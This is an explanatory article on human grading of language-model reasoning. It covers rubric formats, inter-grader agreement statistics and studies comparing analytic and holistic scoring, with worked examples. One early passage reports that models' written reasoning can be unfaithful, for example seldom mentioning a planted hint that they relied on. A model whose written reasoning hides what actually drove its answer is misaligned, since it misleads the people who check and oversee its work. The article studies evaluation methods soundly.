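# Analytic or holistic rubrics for humans grading model reasoning

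## What a grader of model reasoning has to judge

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually work through a hard problem in writing before giving an answer. In human grading of model reasoning, people called graders read and judge that writing. A solution is one piece of written reasoning, together with its final answer if it has one. Graders usually work from a rubric, a scoring guide that sets out what to look for. With a holistic rubric, they give one overall score that takes all the criteria into account together, while with an analytic rubric they score each criterion separately. AI researchers also ask graders to find the first false step in a solution, or to pick the better of two solutions.

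For many problems a program can compare the final answer with a key, which costs far less than having a person read the solution. But proof problems often have no final answer to compare, and a correct answer can rest on a bad argument. The model may have memorised the answer, guessed it, or made an error whose effect cancelled out. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collects 237 model solutions to hard physics questions and labels the answer and the reasoning separately. In 24 solutions, the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. That is about one in six of the solutions with a right answer. The labels came from physicists and a debate between AI models, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases, so the count depends on some close judgements.

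### Who grades, and for what

Ranking models is the most visible use of these grades. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested models on 60 proof problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth up to 7 points each. The team built an automatic grader but based its main results on human experts' grades. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026, a year after Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35. When models are this strong, a grader's decision to deduct one point for a small slip can change their ranking.

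Human judgements also serve as training data. Preferences between answers and labels on steps are used to train a model towards reasoning that people rate more highly. Yeadon and colleagues credit earlier work by Lightman and colleagues with establishing that labels on steps are a stronger training signal than labels on outcomes. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) make a related argument that analytic scores, unlike a single overall score, show developers which criteria a system fails, so they can work on those. Their own experiments used automated judges rather than people.

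The third use of human grades is to check automated judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the dominant check is whether the judge agrees with humans. This requires large sets of careful human grades. Luong and colleagues released 1,000 such grades. The dataset in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) covers 145 competition problems, with solutions from three models. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs, each in the field where they publish. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues instead planted errors in correct proofs, so they knew the errors in advance. In all of these, the human grade is the standard, so a judge that reproduces a human mistake will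 look accurate.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle use a small core program, the kernel, to check every inference in a formal argument, so nobody needs to grade that argument's validity. Ospanov and colleagues describe this as an objective alternative to assessing proofs in ordinary language. But the check covers only the formal version. If whoever translates a model's prose into Lean corrects a false sentence, the kernel accepts the corrected proof even though the model's sentence was false. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. Human grading therefore matters most for reasoning without a formal version, including physics derivations like those above and untranslated prose proofs.

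A high grade does not show that the written reasoning produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when the question influences the answer directly. Unfaithful reasoning may look plausible without representing the computation behind the answer. Researchers test for it by planting a hint in the question, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' reliance on such hints appears in their written reasoning less than 20% of the time.

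The same gap appears at the level of single steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models continue many times from just before and just after a given step, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps mention a possible error in the setup. The earlier one left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged, while the later one raised it from about 52% to about 94%. A reader has little in the text to tell them apart. A grader can still judge whether the argument holds for someone who checks it.

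### One flawed solution in five formats

Take the task of proving that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. A model writes:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers.
2. One of the three factors is divisible by 3.
3. Two of the factors are even, so the product is even.
4. The product is divisible by both 2 and 3, so it is divisible by 6.

Step 3 is false whenever n is even. For n = 4, the factors are 3, 4 and 5, and only 4 is even. The conclusion still holds, because one even factor is enough to make the product even. But the error is more than loose wording. Two even factors would make the product a multiple of 4 and, with step 2, a multiple of 12, but for n = 2 the product is 6.

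A grader who notices the error and regards it as minor might leave the following records.

| Format | What the grader decides | Record for this solution |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic rubric, 0–7 | One overall score | 6 |
| Analytic rubric, four criteria, 0–3 each | A score on each criterion | Logical correctness 2, clarity 3, fluency 3, understanding 3 |
| Checklist | Yes or no to each question | Correct factorisation: yes. Valid argument for divisibility by 3: yes. Valid argument for divisibility by 2: no. Correct final inference: yes |
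| Step label | The first false step | Step 3 |
| Pairwise preference | The better of two solutions | The rival solution, if it differs only in having "at least one factor is even" at step 3 |

The 6 follows the guide that Luong and colleagues gave their experts, in which 7 is for a fully correct and rigorous proof, 6 for an almost correct one with minor errors, 1 for mostly incorrect work with some relevant results, and 0 for completely incorrect or irrelevant work. Experts could also use the whole numbers in between. Someone who sees only the 6 cannot tell where the fault is, or whether it is a false step or a missing justification. A score out of 7 can also come from an analytic rubric. The marking schemes that Ospanov and colleagues used for problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad assign points to parts of a proof, and a grader who adds up those points is grading analytically.

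The four criteria are the characteristics that mathematics professors in Moore's (2016) *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* agreed matter most in a well-written proof. Fluency includes notation, layout and grammar, and the professors gave it little weight in the overall score. The analytic record shows that the fault is in the logic, not the exposition. But a grader who thinks that whoever wrote step 3 has not grasped how even and odd numbers alternate might also take a point off understanding, and so deduct two points for one error.

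A checklist is an analytic rubric whose criteria are yes-or-no questions. (Some writers on education reserve "rubric" for guides that describe several levels of quality on each criterion, and would not count a checklist as one.) What a checklist records depends heavily on how its questions are worded. If the third question asked only whether the solution concludes that the product is even, the answer would be yes and the checklist would show no fault. Graders can also use a holistic score and a checklist on the same output. One of the datasets analysed in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) contains model outputs that three experts scored both ways, with an overall score from 1 to 5 and with yes-or-no questions about the parts of the instruction.

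A step label needs a rule for what counts as false. Yeadon and colleagues mark the earliest numbered step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error under this rule, although a false statement made along the way is. An incomplete justification does not by itself make a plausible claim an error. Step 2 gives no reason why one factor must be divisible by 3, and step 4 does not mention that 2 and 3 have no common factor, but neither step gets the label because both claims are true. Step 3 gets it because it makes the first false claim. It would get the same label if the error had invalidated the whole proof, because the label records where the error is but not how serious it is.

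A pairwise preference records only which of two solutions is better. The divisibility solution loses to the corrected version and would beat a version that stopped after step 2, but neither result shows how good it is. However, graders commonly use the same numerical scale differently, and preferences hold up better than scores when they do, as Huynh and colleagues point out. A strict grader and a lenient one can record the same preference while giving quite different scores.

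### Missing an error and charging for it

Suppose three graders score the solution 7, 6 and 4. The grader who gave a 7 already knew that the product is even, saw step 3 reach that conclusion, and read on. The other two noticed that the claim fails for even n. The one who gave a 6 considered it a slip that a few words would fix. The one who gave a 4 decided that the solution never proved divisibility by 2, which is half of the task.

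The grader who gave a 7 missed the false step, while the graders who gave a 6 and a 4 both found it but weighed it differently. Scores alone are not enough to distinguish a difference in detection from a difference in weighing, because a grader who noticed the error but thought it too trivial to deduct points for would also give a 7.

Graders have to find errors and weigh the work, and Moore's *When Mathematicians Grade Proofs, Why Don't They Agree?* (2014) includes both among the reasons professors' scores vary. Moore lists performance errors by the grader, which would include overlooking a flaw, separately from judgements about how serious an error is and how well the student understands. The other two reasons are the grader's general disposition towards grading and the context. Graders can also weigh work differently when there is no error to find. In *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades*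 (2011), 202 scientists and educators graded a student's bare statement that 16/64 = 1/4. Nobody disputed that the answer was correct, and over 77% gave full credit, but a minority withheld some of it, in some cases because they wanted to see how the student got there.

A study's designer needs different remedies for missed errors and for disagreements over how serious an error is. A second reader may catch an error that the first one missed, but cannot settle how much it should lower the score, so the rubric has to specify that. The scale in *QEDBENCH* does this in part, assigning 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for an oversight in exposition. Its graders also wrote a justification and marked the location of each error, which lets a later reader see whether two experts with different scores had found the same flaw. Yeadon and colleagues removed most of the weighing by asking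 for the first false step instead of the step most responsible for the final answer. They reasoned that judging the later importance of an error is less reliable.

### Terms for how well the grading works

Severity is a grader's tendency to score lower than other graders on work of the same quality. A grader who scored many solutions lower than other graders did would be severe, but one low score for the divisibility solution is not enough. *Beyond reliability*, a study of people who rated simulation exercises, used "hawks" for the strictest raters and "doves" for the most lenient.

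The halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria. A grader who likes the neat factorisation may let step 3 pass when scoring logical correctness, and a grader annoyed by step 3 may mark down clarity even though every sentence is clear. Rao and Callison-Burch try to reduce this effect in automated judges by having the judge score each criterion in a separate call. A person who fills in all four scores in one sitting does not separate them this way, so an analytic rubric alone does not guarantee four independent judgements.

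Agreement is how often, or how closely, graders give the same score to the same solution. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the solutions. The two can differ. If every solution in a batch is flawless and every grader gives each one a 7, agreement is complete, but reliability can't be estimated because the scores don't vary.

Validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the quality its users care about. If two graders both miss the flaw in step 3 and give the proof a 7, they agree perfectly, but their score overstates the proof's correctness. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and each further use needs its own support. Evidence that a 0–7 score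 tracks the soundness of written proofs would justify using it to rank models as proof writers, but not to measure how closely the text follows the model's own computation.

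## How to read a figure for agreement between graders

Before relying on human grades, researchers usually have two people grade some of the same solutions independently and then report how well the grades match. The same grades can have an agreement of 90% by one statistic and 0.44 by another. The right statistic depends on whether the graders give labels or scores, how many graders there are, and how often they use each label.

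### Five statistics and the data they suit

Percent agreement, written P_o, is the number of solutions that two graders scored the same, divided by the number they both graded. With three or more graders, researchers can average it over all pairs. It can mislead because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if their few rejections have nothing to do with the quality of the work.

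Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the rate of agreement expected if both graders kept their own pass rates but assigned passes at random. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when their rate of agreement equals P_e, and negative when it is lower.

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes sense for "correct" and "incorrect" but not for a 0–7 scale, where 7 against 6 is a much smaller disagreement than 7 against 0. Quadratic weighted kappa uses the squared difference between scores:

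κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every score by one grader with every score by the other, regardless of which solutions the scores belong to. A gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla and English, two physicians rated 600 model answers on a five-level correctness scale. Their ratings were identical for 62.5% of the answers and within one level of each other for 93.8%, and the weighted kappa was 0.76. Readers could form quite different impressions of the same ratings depending on which of these figures they saw.

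Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same solution, and D_e is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, such as 0 or 1 for labels or the squared difference for scores. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades, so it suits large projects in which each person grades only part of the work. With two graders, unordered labels and no missing grades, alpha is often close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because kappa uses each grader's own pass rate and alpha pools the two. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, calls them equivalent in this case, which is slightly loose. Fleiss' kappa, a common choice for three or more graders, also pools the pass rates, and *Consensus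 Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) points out that it is therefore not really an extension of Cohen's.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It estimates reliability and has two main forms:

Consistency ICC = V_s / (V_s + V_e)

Absolute-agreement ICC = V_s / (V_s + V_g + V_e)

The variance components are V_s, the variation between solutions; V_g, the variation between graders in severity; and V_e, the remaining variation. Differences in severity lower the figure only in the absolute-agreement form. Either form can describe a single grader's scores or the average of several graders' scores. The average is more reliable, so a study needs to state which one it reports.

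| Data | Graders | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts, unordered labels | Two | Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa |
| Ordered scores, such as 0–7 | Two | Quadratic weighted kappa, with the shares of identical scores and of scores within one point |
| Labels or scores, some missing | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha, with a suitable measure of disagreement |
| Numerical scores | Two or more | Intraclass correlation, in the form that matches the use of the scores |

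### A grader who is always one point stricter

Suppose one grader gives four solutions 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a stricter grader gives them 6, 4, 2 and 0. The scores correlate perfectly, yet the graders never give the same score. Suppose the same two people then grade four better solutions, and the lenient grader gives 7, 7, 6 and 6 while the strict one gives 6, 6, 5 and 5.

| Statistic | Varied solutions | Mostly good solutions |
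|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.91 | 0.33 |

A correlation therefore cannot show that two graders are interchangeable. The table also shows that the absolute-agreement ICC and weighted kappa depend on the solutions as well as the graders. If one grader is a point stricter, both statistics drop only a little when scores are spread from 0 to 7, but they drop a lot when nearly every solution deserves a 6 or a 7. As models improve and their scores bunch near the top, these statistics can fall even if the graders work as before.

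Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and the absolute-agreement forms of the ICC. If the consistency form is clearly higher, some graders are systematically stricter than others. Whether this matters depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of ratings of photographs, notes that consistency is enough for putting items in order, but a fixed cut-off needs absolute agreement. With a pass mark of 6, the lenient grader above passes all four good solutions, while the strict one passes two. Consistency is enough for ranking models only if the same people grade every model's solutions, because otherwise a model can rank lower just because the strict grader scored it.

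### Why 90% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.44 or 0.80

Two graders each judge 100 proofs as correct or incorrect. Here are two possible outcomes.

| | Mostly correct batch | Balanced batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 85 | 45 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first grader says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
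| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the mostly correct batch, each grader passes 90 proofs, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the balanced batch, each grader passes 50, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. By a common convention, agreement would be "moderate" in the first batch (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" in the second (0.61 to 0.80).

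The lower kappa reflects a real difference in the grades, though statisticians often call this a paradox. In the mostly correct batch, each grader rejects ten proofs, and the other grader also rejects only five of those. In the balanced batch, each grader rejects 50, and the other also rejects 45 of them. If the purpose of grading is to find flawed proofs, the graders in the mostly correct batch have given much less evidence that they can do so reliably.

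*BanTMedQA* reports an extreme gap between raw agreement and kappa. Two physicians checked 2,000 reference answers, and each approved 95% of them. They agreed on 90.4% of the answers, but kappa was −0.011. Each rejected 100 answers, and only four of those rejections overlapped, when random rejection would have given about five. The study also reports 0.81 for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and 0.89 for Gwet's AC1, two statistics meant to be less sensitive to lopsided labels. It rightly does not claim high chance-corrected agreement. The physicians may well have been right that most of the answers were good, but their ratings give no evidence that they could pick out the same bad ones.

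PABAK and AC1 do not resolve this problem. For yes-or-no verdicts, PABAK is 2P_o − 1, so it is 0.80 for both batches of proofs and adds nothing to the 90% agreement. AC1 is 0.88 for the mostly correct batch and 0.80 for the balanced one, so it ranks the batches in the opposite order from kappa. A simpler addition is the agreement on each label separately. For the label "incorrect", this is twice the number of proofs both graders rejected, divided by the sum of the two graders' rejection counts. It is 50% in the mostly correct batch and 90% in the balanced one.

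Kappa still depends on the mix of sound and flawed proofs, not only on the graders' skill. Suppose two graders each make the wrong call on 5% of sound proofs and 5% of flawed ones, independently of each other. They will agree on about 90.5% of proofs whatever share of them is sound. But their kappa will be about 0.81 if half the proofs are sound, 0.61 if 90% are, and 0.33 if 97% are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots similar curves and finds that the drop in kappa becomes evident once the more common label covers over 60% of cases.

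This makes the criteria of an analytic rubric hard to compare. If almost every solution passes on clarity and about half pass on logical correctness, clarity will tend to have the lower kappa even if graders judge both equally well. A designer who rewrote the clarity criterion because of its lower kappa might be changing a criterion that already worked. *AVCORP* (2026), in which graders pass or fail written reasoning about who is lying in the game Avalon, shows how large this effect can be. On three of its four criteria, a pair of graders agreed on 199 of 200 judgements. Kappa was 0.957 where about 6% of the reasoning failed, 0.886 where about 2% failed, and 0 where one grader failed a single item and the other, in a pair that included an automated judge, failed none. On the fourth criterion everything passed, which leaves kappa undefined.

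Adding graders or using a finer scale does not remove the problem. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* finds it in all kappa-like measures. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated summaries of legal reasoning. Nearly all their scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, and the weighted kappas became unstable too.

### From agreement to a grader's error rate

If proofs really are correct or incorrect, it is tempting to work out from double grading how often a single grader is wrong. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, did this after their judges agreed on 90.4% of doubly graded proofs. Let p be the chance that a grader gives the wrong verdict. Two graders agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p². So:

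0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0

p = (1 − √0.808) / 2 ≈ 0.05

The equation has another solution, p ≈ 0.95, because two graders who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often. Choosing 5% assumes that the graders are better than chance. The calculation also assumes that they err independently and at the same rate, and that they are as likely to pass a flawed proof as to fail a sound one.

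Even if only the last assumption fails, the formula can understate the error rate. Suppose 20 of 100 proofs are flawed, and each grader independently accepts half of the flawed proofs but never rejects a sound one. The graders will agree on all 80 sound proofs and, on average, on 10 of the flawed ones, which is 90% agreement. The formula gives an error rate of 5.3%, but each grader misjudges 10% of all the proofs and 50% of the flawed ones.

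Unequal error rates are realistic. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compares an automated proof grader with human labels and finds a false-accept rate of 8.7% and a false-reject rate of 18.1%. For people, the false-accept rate may well be the higher of the two, since Dekoninck and colleagues traced most of their judges' disagreements to overlooked errors.

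The assumption that graders make errors independently is harder to defend, because an error that is subtle for one mathematician is usually subtle for another. In the following example, 60 of 100 proofs are sound and 40 are flawed, and eight of the flaws are so subtle that both graders miss them.

| | 60 sound proofs | 40 flawed proofs | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 54 | 8 | 62 |
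| Both say "incorrect" | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Only the first grader says "correct" | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Only the second grader says "correct" | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Whoever ran the study would see only the last column. Agreement is 90%, kappa is 0.77, and the formula again gives an error rate of 5.3%. But each grader passed ten flawed proofs and failed three sound ones, an error rate of 13%. Of the 62 proofs that both graders passed, eight are flawed.

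Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general formula. They studied pairs of language models judging claims, but the algebra is the same for people. If two readers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, each grader accepts a quarter of the flawed proofs, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is about 0.73. If their errors were independent, both would accept 6.25% of the flawed proofs, or between two and three of them. The correlation raises this by 13.75 percentage points to 20%, or eight proofs. Double grading alone is not enough to estimate ρ, because it doesn't show whether two graders who agree are both right or both wrong.

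Agreement gives a lower limit on the graders' error rate. Whenever two graders disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, exactly one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 9.6% means an average error rate of at least 4.8%. The estimate of 5% is therefore close to the lowest rate the data allow, and it would be safer to read it as "at least 5%". To find out how much higher the true rate is, a study needs some proofs whose flaws are known independently, such as the proofs with planted errors that Ospanov and colleagues used, or another reader who is likely to notice different things. Luong and colleagues suggest that their automatic grader may catch details that human graders overlook, although it sometimes misses high-level logical errors.

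The same gap affects anyone who uses human grades to check automated judges. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, imagine labels that are 90% accurate. A judge that is always right would match 90% of them. A judge that is only 80% accurate would also match 90% if it repeated every human mistake and got another 10% of the items wrong.

### Scales with different numbers of levels

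Percent agreement is not a fair way to compare how well graders agree on a holistic score and on an analytic total if the two scales have different numbers of possible values. Four criteria scored 0–3 give a total with 13 possible values, from 0 to 12, while a holistic scale might have only four.

Suppose two graders score five solutions with an analytic rubric. One gives totals of 12, 10, 7, 5 and 2, and the other gives 11, 9, 7, 4 and 3. They agree on one solution in five, or 20%. If the same totals are grouped into four bands (0–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12), the graders agree on four solutions in five, or 80%.

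Graders have more chances to disagree when they score more criteria. If they match on 90% of solutions on each of four criteria, and their disagreements are independent across criteria, they will match on all four for only about 66% of solutions. Totals can also hide disagreement. If one grader deducts a single point for logic and another deducts a single point for clarity, both give 11 out of 12.

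Correcting for chance only partly helps. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses a version of PABAK that takes chance agreement to be 1/k on a scale with k levels, so a scale with more levels has less chance agreement to exceed. Yeadon and colleagues also compare agreement on step labels with chance. When the physicists and the debate between models both identified a false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% by chance. The 51.4% looks better next to that 15.1% than next to the 79.3% agreement on whether a solution contained any error, a yes-or-no question on which a coin toss would give 50%.

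Kappa can also change when the levels change. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), two people sorted 60 messages by intent, and kappa between them rose from 0.47 to 0.60 when the researchers merged the categories into four broader groups. Most of the disagreements had been between neighbouring categories, such as "idea" and "decision". Merging is sometimes sensible. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators agreed on 68% of items with a five-level rubric, for a kappa of 0.54, so the researchers based their figures on a two-way distinction. But merged labels make coarser distinctions, and higher agreement on them is not evidence that the finer rubric has improved.

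To compare formats fairly, a study should have comparable graders score the same solutions in both formats, then compare the intraclass correlations (ICCs). Doubling every score to turn a 0–7 scale into a 0–14 scale leaves the ICC unchanged. Very coarse scales can still lose real differences between solutions, which lowers the ICC but raises percent agreement.

### What a study should report

A study should name its statistic exactly, including the weighting for a weighted kappa and the form for an ICC, and report it for each criterion alongside the percent agreement. An average over many labels is especially hard to interpret. In Zhou, Li and colleagues' *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people applied 17 error codes to 42 records of AI agents at work and agreed 86.8% of the time, averaged over the codes. Two people who each applied a code at random to 7% of the records would agree about 87% of the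 time, so the figure means little without the frequency of each code.

These frequencies are the base rates, and a study should give them for each grader. For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest way is to print the full two-by-two table, as *BanTMedQA* does, because readers can then calculate any statistic they prefer. The study should use the grades people gave before they discussed their disagreements. If graders could decline to judge a solution, it should also report how often they did. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) calculates agreement only where neither physician abstained. This rule is reasonable, but it may remove some of the hardest cases.

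An agreement figure is more precise when more solutions have been graded twice. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), a study in which coders classified newspaper articles, one pair had a kappa of 0.47 on the 40 articles they shared, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.73. Pooling all 120 shared articles gave 0.74, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.85. Base rates also affect precision, because when failures are rare, 100 doubly graded proofs contain too few of them to estimate kappa well. By the standard large-sample formula, the kappa of 0.80 for the balanced batch of 100 proofs has an interval from about 0.68 to 0.92, while the kappa of 0.44 for the mostly correct batch has one from about 0.16 to 0.73.

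Ordinary formulas also make the interval too narrow when several solutions answer the same problem, because a problem that confuses graders once is likely to confuse them again. To account for this, *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), which has people grade individual steps of reasoning, repeatedly resamples whole questions, with all their solutions and grades, and recalculates the statistic each time. It also reports raw agreement, alpha and agreement on the rarer label. An adequate report for the mostly correct batch above could be this short: "Two graders independently judged 100 randomly chosen proofs, one per problem. Each passed 90, and they gave the same verdict on 90. Kappa was 0.44 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.73). Both graders rejected the same five proofs."

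## What studies in education found about analytic and holistic scoring

Researchers in education and medicine have compared analytic and holistic scoring for decades, mostly on student essays, school science tasks and clinical examinations. Neither format has consistently given more reliable scores. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) describes the evidence as mixed and inconclusive. This is partly because few studies have comparable graders score the same work in both formats, and partly because researchers use "analytic" for anything from a list of yes-or-no questions to grading assignments one at a time.

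### Comparisons on essays and science tasks

Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers to analytic or holistic grading of English writing by four 12-year-olds, who had each done four assignments. The 13 teachers in the analytic group received and graded the assignments one at a time over a semester, then gave each student an overall grade. The 11 in the holistic group received all the assignments at once and gave only overall grades. Pairs of teachers gave the same overall grade 66% of the time in the analytic group (kappa 0.60) and 46% of the time in the holistic group (kappa 0.41).

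"Analytic" here meant grading assignments one at a time rather than criterion by criterion. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be grading its solution to each problem, then giving it an overall mark. The analytic group also had months to get to know the students' work, which may explain some of its advantage. The evidence is also limited because there were only four students, so one borderline case can shift the figures considerably. The reported 91 pairs of teachers in the analytic group would require 14 teachers, not 13. If grades one step apart count as agreement, the gap shrinks to 94% against 90%.

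Teachers in both groups ranked the students in nearly the same order and gave similar reasons for their grades. They disagreed mostly about which grade a given quality of work deserved. They differed more in weighing the work than in noticing its features, the distinction drawn earlier with the flawed divisibility proof.

Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, studied undergraduate essays over four years. Two assessors marked each essay, using a holistic guide for 212 essays and an analytic one for 62. Holistic and analytic scores for the same essay did not differ significantly. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones did.

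However, each assessor gave every essay both kinds of score, so the scores were not independent. An assessor who has just given an essay 65 overall probably won't give its parts scores that add up to 50. The finding about rubric type also concerns how high the scores were, and two formats can produce the same average score even if graders disagree much more in one of them.

*Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment* (Çetin, 2011), a study of 31 novice English teachers in Turkey, found that scores correlated more strongly between two holistic graders (0.78) than between two analytic graders (0.68) or between a holistic grader and an analytic one (0.60). But the holistic graders had no written rubric, so the study compared general impressions with an eight-criterion rubric. Each pairing also scored different essays. The holistic pairs' scores were more spread out, which tends to raise a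 correlation. With only 64 essays in the holistic condition and 138 in the analytic one, the gap between 0.78 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance.

*Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016) describes a much larger comparison, which used short texts by 1,365 German students in Grade 8. Two groups of seven graders scored the texts, and two people belonged to both groups. One group judged each text against 14 yes-or-no criteria, such as punctuation, coherence and main content. The other rated its overall impression of each text on a five-level scale, and also rated content, style and language correctness separately. Training took about 80 hours per grader for each system.

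| Score | Median reliability between two graders |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no criterion | 0.46 (kappa) |
| Overall impression | 0.69 (ICC) |
| Sum of the 14 criteria | 0.73 (ICC) |

Kappa for yes-or-no criteria is comparable in size to an intraclass correlation (ICC), so a typical single criterion was much less reliable than the overall impression. Graders agreed so little on vocabulary that the researchers dropped it from later analyses. Another criterion failed on some tasks because its verdicts fell so heavily on one side, which lowers kappa (the base-rate problem). Summing the criteria made up for their low individual reliability, but the sum doesn't show where a text went wrong.

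The two systems measured largely the same thing. The researchers estimated that, without grader error, the two measures of language correctness would correlate at 0.96 or more on each of the four tasks. The overall impression depended more on content than on language correctness, correlating at 0.94 to 0.98 with the content rating but only at 0.65 to 0.76 with language correctness.

Scientific work is closer to model reasoning than essays are. In 1998, Klein, Stecher and colleagues compared the two formats on hands-on science tasks for students in Grades 5, 8 and 10. Analytic scoring took much longer but produced more consistent scores between readers. When the researchers averaged over all the questions in a task, however, holistic scores were as reliable as analytic ones. The two kinds of score also correlated very highly after correction for inconsistency between readers. Having two readers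 per answer did not seem a cost-effective way to make task scores more reliable.

In the German study, the individual analytic criteria were less reliable than the overall rating, while in the science study, analytic scoring was more consistent than holistic scoring. In both studies, though, the difference in reliability mostly disappeared in the total score. These results give little reason to use the slower analytic format for ranking students or models by a single number.

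Graders may still prefer analytic scores for diagnosis. Waltman, Kahn and Koency (1998), in *Alternative approaches to scoring*, compared two ways of scoring six middle-school science tasks, and the graders overwhelmingly favoured the more analytic one for information on how to improve teaching. Their preference does not show that the information was reliable. Schipolowski and Böhme concluded that many of their criteria were not reliable enough for feedback to individual students. Unreliable criterion scores are less of a problem for a developer looking for a model's weak points than for a teacher, because the developer can average each criterion over many solutions, which reduces random grading error.

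Careful training can make analytic scores fairly consistent. *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System* (Bang, 2013) analysed over 9,000 papers, each scored by two trained teachers from 1 to 6, overall and on six criteria. The two teachers' scores were within one point of each other 89% to 93% of the time. This is a lenient test on a six-point scale, because two graders who gave scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 at random to 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of papers would still pass it 68% of the time.

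Reviews of the wider literature offer some support for analytic rubrics. In 2007, Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and used with examples or training. But Jönsson and Balan note that most assessments in that review fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability.

Ellison (2026) reviewed 63 higher education studies in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*. The studies described their rubrics too inconsistently for Ellison to sort them into simple types. Ellison also measured student outcomes and perceptions of marking and feedback, rather than agreement between graders. The review therefore cannot show which format makes grading more reliable.

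### Checklists and expert shortcuts in medicine

Medical schools often test clinical skill with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which examiners score candidates at each of a series of timed stations. Examiners may use a checklist of actions, such as asking about a particular symptom, or a global rating scale. A global scale usually covers a few broad qualities, such as organisation or technical fluency, so it is less detailed than a checklist but not always purely holistic.

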